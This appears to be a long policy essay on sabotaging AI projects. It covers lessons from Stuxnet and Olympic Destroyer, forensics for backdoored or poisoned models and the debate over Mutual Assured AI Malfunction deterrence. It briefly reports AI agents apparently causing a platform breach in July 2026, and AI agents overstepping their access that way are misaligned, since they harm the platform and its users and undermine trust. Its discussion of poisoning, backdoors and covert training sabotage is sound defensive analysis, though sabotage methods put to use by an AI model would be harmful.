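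SentinelOne points out that engineers could have exposed the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a separate system. Comparison runs could also expose sabotage in AI training, but only if the second system is truly separate. Two machines that share a network and administrators may both contain the saboteur's code, and would then produce the same wrong answer. A developer could keep a small comparison cluster with its own administrators and its own approved copy of the software.

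### Olympic Destroyer

Computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, began to fail around the start of the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Wi-Fi stopped working in the stadium, televisions went blank in the press centre, and the official website went offline, so some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Technicians rebuilt the systems overnight and restored the main services after about 12 hours. The organisers soon confirmed an attack but declined to say who was behind it.

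Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis within three days and named the program Olympic Destroyer. Over the following weeks, analysts found features that resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

In March the Russian security company Kaspersky showed that the strongest link to North Korea was forged. The program contained a record of how it was built, and this record matched an earlier tool used by Lazarus, a North Korean group. However, the record did not fit the program itself. Coincidence could hardly explain the mismatch, so somebody had most likely copied the record to incriminate Lazarus.

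The attackers had disguised their servers less carefully than their program, and evidence from the servers pointed to Russia. *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (2019), by the journalist Andy Greenberg, describes how an analyst at the security company FireEye started with infected documents connected to the attack. The analyst traced the servers behind them to infrastructure that Russian hackers had used against American election systems in 2016.

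Russia also had a plausible motive, because Olympic officials had banned its national team over doping. North Korea had less reason to disrupt a ceremony in which its athletes marched with South Korea's.

About two weeks after the attack, anonymous American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers, and Britain publicly blamed the same agency. Russia denies involvement. The charges are detailed, but a court may never test the evidence, because Russia is unlikely to hand the officers over.

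### Attribution and deterrence

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, and that investigators establish it by asking questions at three levels. Technical questions concern how the attack worked and what traces it left. Operational questions concern the whole campaign, including how much preparation, skill and inside knowledge it required. Strategic questions concern who was responsible, what they wanted and how the victim should respond.

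Investigators can use answers at one level to find mistakes at another. In the Olympic Destroyer case, an early technical clue pointed to North Korea, but the servers and the political circumstances fitted Russia better. With Stuxnet, investigators could explain the code in detail and infer that the attackers had inside knowledge of Natanz, but the code alone could not show which government had given the order. Zetter writes that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, and most specialists now agree, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

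Investigators from rival countries may also agree on technical matters but disagree on political ones. Antiy praises the technical quality of SentinelOne's research but claims that the company timed the release to support American psychological warfare in the Middle East.

#### What a copied clue is worth

The odds calculation from the ByteDance case also shows how planted evidence works. Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 10 that a particular group carried out an attack, then find a code feature that appears in 60% of that group's attacks and 2% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 2 = 30, which raises the odds to 30 to 10, a 75% chance that the group is responsible.

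If other attackers copy this feature, so that it appears in 20% of their attacks, the ratio falls to 3 and the chance that the group is responsible is only 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why a well-known clue loses value once others can imitate it. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as servers used for years in other operations, loses less value.

#### Whether large attacks stay anonymous

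Deterrence by threat of punishment works only if the victim knows whom to punish. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that computer viruses, unlike missiles, usually don't show who sent them. On this view, an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation.

Jon Lindsay replies in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that identifying the attacker gets easier as attacks become more serious. A large operation involves more people, reconnaissance and equipment, all of which can leave evidence. The victim of a serious attack will also spend more on finding the attacker. If each action had an independent 1% chance of leaving an identifying trace, an operation with 10 actions would have about a 10% chance of leaving at least one, and an operation with 300 actions would have about a 95% chance.

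The Olympic Destroyer case supports Lindsay's argument, since investigators had substantial evidence within weeks. The fast16 case is harder for him to explain, because it required rare expertise and probably years of effort but stayed secret for two decades, possibly because its developers designed it not to spread beyond the target's network, which left little for outsiders to find. The amount of evidence seems to depend on an operation's reach as well as the effort behind it. Other operations may remain undiscovered, which would make attribution look more successful than it is.

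Lindsay's argument also assumes that the victim knows it has been attacked. While Natanz's engineers were blaming their centrifuges, Iran had nobody to retaliate against. Attribution that takes years may also come too late to protect an AI project, which would make sabotage between rival AI powers harder to deter.

### What investigators can establish about an AI system

An investigator who suspects that somebody has tampered with an AI model may not have access to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that access determines what an investigator can collect, preserve and conclude. They illustrate this with an imaginary financial company whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer, the company and a regulator each investigate.

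| Access | Investigator in the example | Available evidence | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Developer of the model | Weights, checkpoints, training data, logs | Poisoned examples used in fine-tuning caused the behaviour | High |
| Partial | Financial company using the model | Prompts, retrieved documents, logs, records of the assistant's actions | A corrupted document doesn't explain the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
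| Outside | Regulator | Inputs, outputs and reported version of the model | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

The confidence ratings are part of the imaginary example, so they illustrate the argument but don't measure how accurate such investigations are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet tested their approach on a collection of real cases. They also warn that even with full access, methods for tracing a large model's behaviour to its training data are often only approximate. Investigators should always consider that there may have been no attack and the model simply produced a harmful answer.

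A developer that finds the poisoned examples may still not know who wrote them. To answer Rid and Buchanan's operational and strategic questions, it would need other evidence, such as records of who supplied the data or who signed in to the cluster.

The company harmed often can't get the evidence that would best explain the harm. Weights and training data last a long time, but the developer usually holds them. The customer is closer to the evidence that disappears fastest, such as the exact text the model received, but can use it only if its systems were already recording it. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach of its platform on July 16, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source.

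An outside investigator has a further problem when the developer updates the model after an incident. In the example, the regulator eventually learns that the model it wants to test is no longer the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, dated record that connects a model's behaviour to the exact version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. There is no standard way to do this yet.

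Investigators also have few earlier AI attacks to compare with a new one. FireEye's analyst could connect the Olympic attack to Russia because other investigators had recorded the servers from 2016. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports of concrete incidents in one public database of AI weaknesses. The much larger AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but these include accidents such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Its contributors also don't consistently fill in optional details, including the attacker's intent.

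### Records and outside investigators

#### Logs

Operators can detect changes to a log if each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Someone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate all the later hashes. If an independent organisation receives the latest hash every hour, the altered log will no longer match the organisation's copy of the hash. "Tamper-evident" is a more accurate name for such logs than the common "tamper-proof", because an intruder can still destroy the log or change entries made since the last hash was sent.

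Protecting a log from alteration secures an entry only after the system has written it. At Natanz, the operators' screens showed false normal readings, so even an unaltered log would have contained them. An AI developer therefore needs records from more than one source. If the training software reports that every chip is busy but the electricity meter shows a sharp fall in consumption, one record is wrong. The meter helps only if an intruder in the cluster can't alter its readings.

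Automatic recovery can destroy useful evidence, because the software that restarts a failed training run within minutes may also clear the affected machines' memory. Operators could save the important parts of memory first, or leave a small random sample of failed machines switched on for investigators. Either would use some computing time, so these steps make most sense for failures without an obvious hardware cause.

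The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically and their providers to report serious incidents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect this to give investigators more logs. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The logging rules also cover how these systems operate, so the logs would probably contain little evidence of sabotage during training.

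#### Checkpoints

Old checkpoints can show when a model changed. Suppose a developer saves one checkpoint a day during a nine-week run and later finds a backdoor. The developer tests the middle checkpoint, then searches the earlier half if the backdoor is there and the later half if it isn't. Repeating this finds the first affected checkpoint among the 63 in about six tests. The developer can then focus on the data, code changes and account activity from a single day.

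This assumes that the developer has a reliable test for the backdoor, that the behaviour did not come and go during training, and that nobody has altered the checkpoints. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and digitally signing checkpoints so that later changes are detectable, though a signature doesn't show that the model was sound when somebody signed it.

Storage costs are manageable if the developer keeps only some of the copies. If each checkpoint is 10 terabytes, 63 daily copies need 630 terabytes, while hourly copies over the same period would need about 15,000. The archive needs the same protection against theft as the latest model.

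#### Outside investigators

Outsiders were able to explain Stuxnet, fast16 and Olympic Destroyer to the public because they had copies of the programs, which also let rival companies check one another's work. An AI developer's weights, training data and logs are usually secret, so an outside investigator has to rely on what the developer provides.

The developer may provide little information in order to protect trade secrets and its customers' data, and it may prefer to blame an embarrassing failure on a technical fault. An attacked government can have similar motives, as the conflicting Iranian statements about Stuxnet suggest. Outside investigators have interests too. Symantec, for example, ends its analysis of fast16 by recommending its own security products.

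One solution is for a developer to agree, before any incident, to let a chosen investigator examine weights and logs on the developer's premises without taking copies away. The agreement would need to specify how soon the investigator gets access, because some evidence disappears within hours, and whether the developer can block publication. A second investigator with the same access could check the conclusions, as Symantec did for SentinelOne.

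Even this might not persuade a government accused of the attack, or its allies. They might accept a technical finding they can reproduce, such as the presence of altered code, but reject the claim about who put it there. An investigator can make agreement easier by publishing the two findings separately, each with its own level of confidence.

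## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

The attackers behind Stuxnet and Olympic Destroyer hid what they were doing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) propose that states make the possibility of sabotage widely understood, so that rivals avoid the most dangerous AI projects. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

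The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a state would act first to stop a project that has not yet harmed anyone, rather than retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

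### The argument and the advice

The argument starts from the premise that states would see a rival's project to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival. A state that alone had superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that could defeat everyone else's, including their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI instead, all countries would be in danger.

Rival states could detect an advanced AI project early, because training the model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings. Disabling the project would be fairly easy, with methods ranging from covert tampering to missile strikes, while protecting it would be slow and expensive. A state that expects sabotage to make its project fail should hold back, and so should its rivals.

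Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major AI powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone endorses it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also treats the argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence.

The proposal's advocates want states to agree on which projects would justify sabotage, explain the steps by which they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

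Someone could accept the forecast and reject the advice, or the reverse. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurs the two, and they examine only the forecast. The forecast is hard to test so far. MIRI asks in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why, apart from export controls, states don't already seem to threaten or sabotage one another's AI development. A supporter could answer that no project has yet looked enough like a bid for dominance. The 2026 strikes on data centres don't settle the question, because the attackers were fighting wars that had begun for other reasons.

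### How much a lead would matter

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons why the first country to build superintelligence might not dominate the world. AI might improve gradually, so that nobody gets far ahead. In 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A country that fell behind might steal the leader's model weights. Nuclear powers might protect their weapons well enough to retaliate even against a state with much better AI.

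Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could grow rapidly during what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. If such systems did ten years of research in one year, a country with a six-month head start could make five years of ordinary progress before its rival began. Nobody knows whether automated research would be that fast, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't base their security on the hope that it won't be, since most leading AI companies are planning for it.

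A supporter of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing model weights as sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. Theft would ease the fear that one country will dominate the others, but not the fear of losing control of the AI, since two countries would then have the dangerous model.

What leaders believe matters as much as whether they are right. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would recognise the danger with enough confidence to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers already have orders to spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Those orders are a good reason to expect preparation, but a weaker reason to expect a president to approve a missile strike on another nuclear power because of a forecast about AI.

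### Red lines and observation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Drawing on established work on deterrence, it lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response: nobody can reach the feared outcome without crossing it, other states can tell when somebody crosses it, and everyone knows where it is. The attacker must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. The government under threat must expect to lose more than it gains by crossing the line, and it must take those losses and gains into account when it decides.

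Hendrycks has suggested that the red line should be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this comes very late, leaving little margin for error. Developers are also likely to approach the line gradually, as AI takes over one research task after another, so there may be no obvious moment to act. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance how close a project is, when even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training.

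Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments could clarify a vague red line over time through talks.

The comparison shows that vague threats can work, but a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of research that AI does is hard to recognise, unlike a failure of the power grid. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the rise mattered. Talks would help only if both sides measured the share in the same way.

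*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Modern War Institute) also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence and that inspections would reduce the risk.

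MIRI finds this circular because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI projects, but that would be much more aggressive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with ordinary spying and develop into agreed inspections. Their answer is reasonable while AI companies are easy to spy on, as they believe most are, but it would weaken as security improved.

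#### The time available

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, state the timing problem in terms of breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to notice and respond within that time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < breakout time

If breakout took six months, for instance, a rival that needed three months to detect the project, one to decide how to respond and one to disable it would succeed with a month to spare. If detection took five months, the rival would be a month too late.

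David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if recursion proved too fast. An earlier line would allow more time but would also rule out a larger share of ordinary AI research, which governments and companies would be reluctant to give up.

#### The right amount of security

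MAIM also conflicts with efforts to protect model weights. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep weights from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. On RAND's scale of security levels, this would be roughly SL3 and certainly not SL5, the strictest.

An AI company has obvious reasons to strengthen its security beyond that point. Its government may want better protection too, and it is hard to leave a system open to only one foreign intelligence service. Inspections might resolve the conflict by letting a developer secure its files while showing rivals what its computers are doing. Rivals would still need a reliable way to stop the project.

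### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A state can deter a rival by denial, which means convincing it that its plan will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the punishment will outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, although the top of its escalation ladder includes attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

MIRI doubts that sabotage can reliably prevent anyone from obtaining superintelligence. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong. Code that damages hardware may reach only some of the machines before staff switch off the rest. The evidence from war games is limited, but the MIRI author had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. In several games, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged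 each other and both continued developing AI, but more slowly.

Sabotage may also become harder with repetition. Barnett and Scher ask whether usable methods could eventually run out, as each side strengthens its defences and uses up its existing ones. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild, move training elsewhere, spread it across several sites or put it underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these defences would be slow and expensive. Large data centres give off so much heat that they are difficult to put underground, and attackers could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because it slows the race if it forces a rival to spend money on protection or choose a less dangerous research method.

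This claim is more modest than the original. A delay could give states time to negotiate, but a rival that expected only a delay would have less reason to hold back.

### A model of delay from lost computing capacity

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long military strikes on chips and data centres would delay superintelligence. It starts with forecasts of the world's computing capacity and the shares that the United States and China will each control. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of an attack, because the model assumes that the United States will partly cut off China's access to foreign chips.

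The model then sets a target for effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a way to train the same AI system with half the calculations, effective compute doubles without new chips. Software progress in the model depends on computing capacity, because researchers need chips for experiments and, later, for AI systems that do research. An attack therefore slows future software progress but can't erase what researchers have already learned.

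Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing capacity has little effect on the timeline, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Attacks on chip production alone can cause a delay up to nearly ten times as long, but only if they come early, because by the time the danger is obvious, the developer already has most of the chips it needs. Attacking both existing capacity and chip production keeps the delay substantial for longer. The most effective scenario adds a continuing campaign that destroys 90% of new capacity every month.

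For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produces a delay of more than three years.

#### Why new chips matter so much

A simplified calculation, which leaves out software progress, shows why the results follow this pattern. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year and a project will succeed when capacity reaches T times today's level. If an attacker destroys a fraction d of today's capacity and construction continues as planned, the delay is:

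delay in years = log₂(1 + d/T)

If the project needs four times today's capacity, destroying 90% of existing chips delays it by log₂(1.225), or about 0.29 years. The table compares this delay with the delays from permanently cutting the supply of new chips by 90% and from doing both.

| Attack | Project needs today's capacity | Project needs 4 times as much | Project needs 16 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
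| Destroy 90% of existing chips | 11 months | 3.5 months | 1 month |
| Cut the supply of new chips by 90% | No delay | 35 months | 39 months |
| Both | 40 months | 40 months | 40 months |

The longer delay estimates are probably too high, because factories would recover and software would improve. A tenfold gain in software efficiency would make up for losing 90% of the hardware.

#### Pooling the surviving chips

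Countries usually divide their chips among many companies, which use some of them to serve customers. After an attack, a government could give most of the surviving chips to its leading developer. The model assumes that the government hands over nine-tenths of them and nine-tenths of later supplies, and that the developer uses them all for research.

If the leading developer had a quarter of the country's capacity before an attack that destroyed half of everything, pooling 90% of what survived would give it 0.9 × 50% = 45% of the original total, or almost twice as many chips as before. In the full model, pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip production, and after some lighter attacks the leading project ends up ahead of its original schedule.

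#### The assumptions behind the result

The three-year limit depends heavily on the assumption that AI will speed up software research. If AI is less useful for research than the model assumes, or if software progress needs more chips, losing hardware would cause a longer delay.

The model also assumes that the country continues building at full speed. Investors and insurers might not want to pay for data centres that a foreign military has just shown it will destroy. The government could pay instead, but it might decide to negotiate, especially if the attack had also damaged the wider economy. The model's estimate of recovery time therefore applies only if the country remains determined to rebuild.

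Pooling the surviving chips is also uncertain. They might be of different types, in distant buildings or without enough power, and moving them into one project would take time. But a government that feared an attack could make the arrangements beforehand.

The model covers only attacks on computing hardware, so it does not estimate how well quiet sabotage of training runs would work. It also does not show that military strikes would be practical. A delay of several years would require attacks on several dozen targets, which would look like the start of a war rather than a limited warning. China would have particular difficulty because it is less able to strike at long distances and because attacking chip production abroad would damage its own supply.

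Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM only has to postpone destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement. A delay of one to three years might be enough if both sides were already close to an agreement. But a country that had just lost its data centres to a foreign attack would probably trust the attacker less and hide its next project better.

### Whether a state would back down

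Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat gives states a reason to comply. A state that obeys gives up the AI programme it would only risk losing if it ignored the threat. If losing the programme is the only penalty, the state might as well continue.

This can be put as a simple calculation. Let V be the value of winning the race, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and L whatever the state loses by trying and failing, compared with holding back. Trying is worse than holding back only if:

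s > V ÷ (V + L)

If the possible loss, L, is zero, no chance of successful sabotage below 100% is enough to deter a project. If winning is worth ten times L, the chance has to be above 91%. If winning is worth the same as L, any chance above 50% is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply only to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion. This would make the threat a considerably stronger deterrent, because a state that avoided those methods could keep its data centres and continue ordinary AI work, and so would have much more to lose by using them. But it works only if rivals can tell permitted work from forbidden work, which again depends on what they can observe.

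MIRI notes that leaders don't always follow such calculations. Many avoid large risks even when the average result looks favourable, which would help deterrence. But a leader who believes that losing the race means permanent subjugation might accept almost any risk to win it.

#### Escalation

The state that threatens sabotage also has to believe it can survive the response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States knew this, it could treat their sabotage threats as a bluff.

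They also observe that most people consider training an AI model normal and bombing a data centre outrageous. Under MAIM, governments would have to reverse that judgement and treat certain training runs as acts of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, as they did with MAD, which people in 1930 would have found absurd. They reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself.

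Attitudes may well change, but a state could attack before its rival had accepted the new rule. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A single government or military commander that hadn't understood the rule could mistake enforcement for the first move in a war.

Critics and supporters also disagree about what to compare MAIM with. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with an uncontrolled race, in which frightened states might attack without any agreed limits. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that a race would also raise the risk of escalation, and adds that a long period of deterrence could do harm of its own. Each country would want AI that strongly favoured its own side while policing rivals, and this might make the systems more likely to seek power.

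Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could instead protect its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. The two strategies would be especially dangerous together. If China believed it had a right to sabotage a project and the United States had promised to retaliate, each would expect the other to back down.

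### Public threats and secret sabotage

A threat can influence only people who know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want each side's readiness to sabotage dangerous projects to be common knowledge. Yet the lower steps of their escalation ladder include covert sabotage, which works best if the victim thinks a chip has failed or a researcher has made a mistake. A victim that never suspects an attack loses time but learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

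Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a state may hold back if it expects sabotage from anyone. This is correct for deterrence by denial, because a developer who expects someone to ruin every large training run has a reason to stop, even without knowing who.

But they also want early, limited attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line. This works only if the victim recognises the attack, knows roughly who did it and understands which activity provoked it. If a corrupted training run looks like a hardware fault, the developer might repeat it with better equipment instead of backing down as the saboteur intended.

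A government could announce that it will stop a certain kind of project and show in general terms that it can, while keeping the details of its methods secret. After an attack, it could privately tell the other government what it had done and why. This would keep some information from the public and other countries, but the victim would know where to look and could repair the weakness, so the same method might not work again.

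An attacker that does not admit responsibility also risks being misunderstood. The victim could blame the wrong country, particularly if a third state had planted false evidence. It could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage, since large clusters break down every day. If both governments had announced that they were ready to sabotage each other, a fault at a tense moment might look like the start of an escalation. A direct line between the governments would help, provided each believed the other's denials.

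### Earlier limits and greater resilience

Some critics want to keep deterrence but change what it applies to. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to observe than a model's abilities. An earlier line would mean that many benefits of AI were lost or delayed, and countries would have to accept limits long before they had clear evidence of danger.

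Barnett and Scher suggest agreements that would lengthen breakout time, such as dismantling some data centres. They mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their warships, and the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. However, algorithms are harder to inspect than ships, so a country could destroy its data centres in front of inspectors and still keep the software knowledge that would let it catch up with fewer chips.

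Two proposals from researchers at RAND rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole system of AI development resilient, so that an attacker would gain less and American progress could continue. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

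Resilience is almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience would make a rival less tempted to attack a data centre, but might do little to reassure a rival that feared what the data centre was producing. Mazarr presumably adds restraint and assurances for this reason, and these would require some of the same inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

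### Government policy

No government appears to have publicly adopted or formally rejected MAIM, though CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, has publicly urged policymakers to put *Superintelligence Strategy* into action.

American policy has focused on winning the AI race and protecting American technology. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made protecting the country's AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority", according to Gekker and colleagues. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 measures to maintain American leadership. That November, an executive order compared the urgency and ambition of the country's AI effort to those of the Manhattan Project. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion article, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026.

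This is hard to reconcile with the restraint MAIM is meant to produce. It isn't a rejection of MAIM, though, because a government can try to win a race and also prepare to sabotage its rivals.

The United States has also not declared how it would respond to an attack on its own AI projects. Gekker and colleagues, writing in July 2026, found no clear government commitment to protect privately owned AI systems and no office in charge of developing one. Their summary table ranks a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance, but a later heading ranks it tenth. They propose a detailed, mostly classified internal plan and a shorter public statement that leaves some doubt about the exact response, which could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

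Such a policy would use deterrence to protect AI projects, whereas MAIM uses it to restrain them. If the policy worked, it would weaken MAIM, because rivals would be more afraid to sabotage an American project whatever its purpose. The United States could try to make an exception for projects it agreed were too dangerous, but it would first have to accept that one of its own projects might be too dangerous.

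Gekker and colleagues also warn that a public commitment could attract attacks by showing rivals which assets are valuable and vulnerable. They think the government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. A policy would therefore have to specify how much proof the government needs before responding, and whether it would act on evidence it could not publish.
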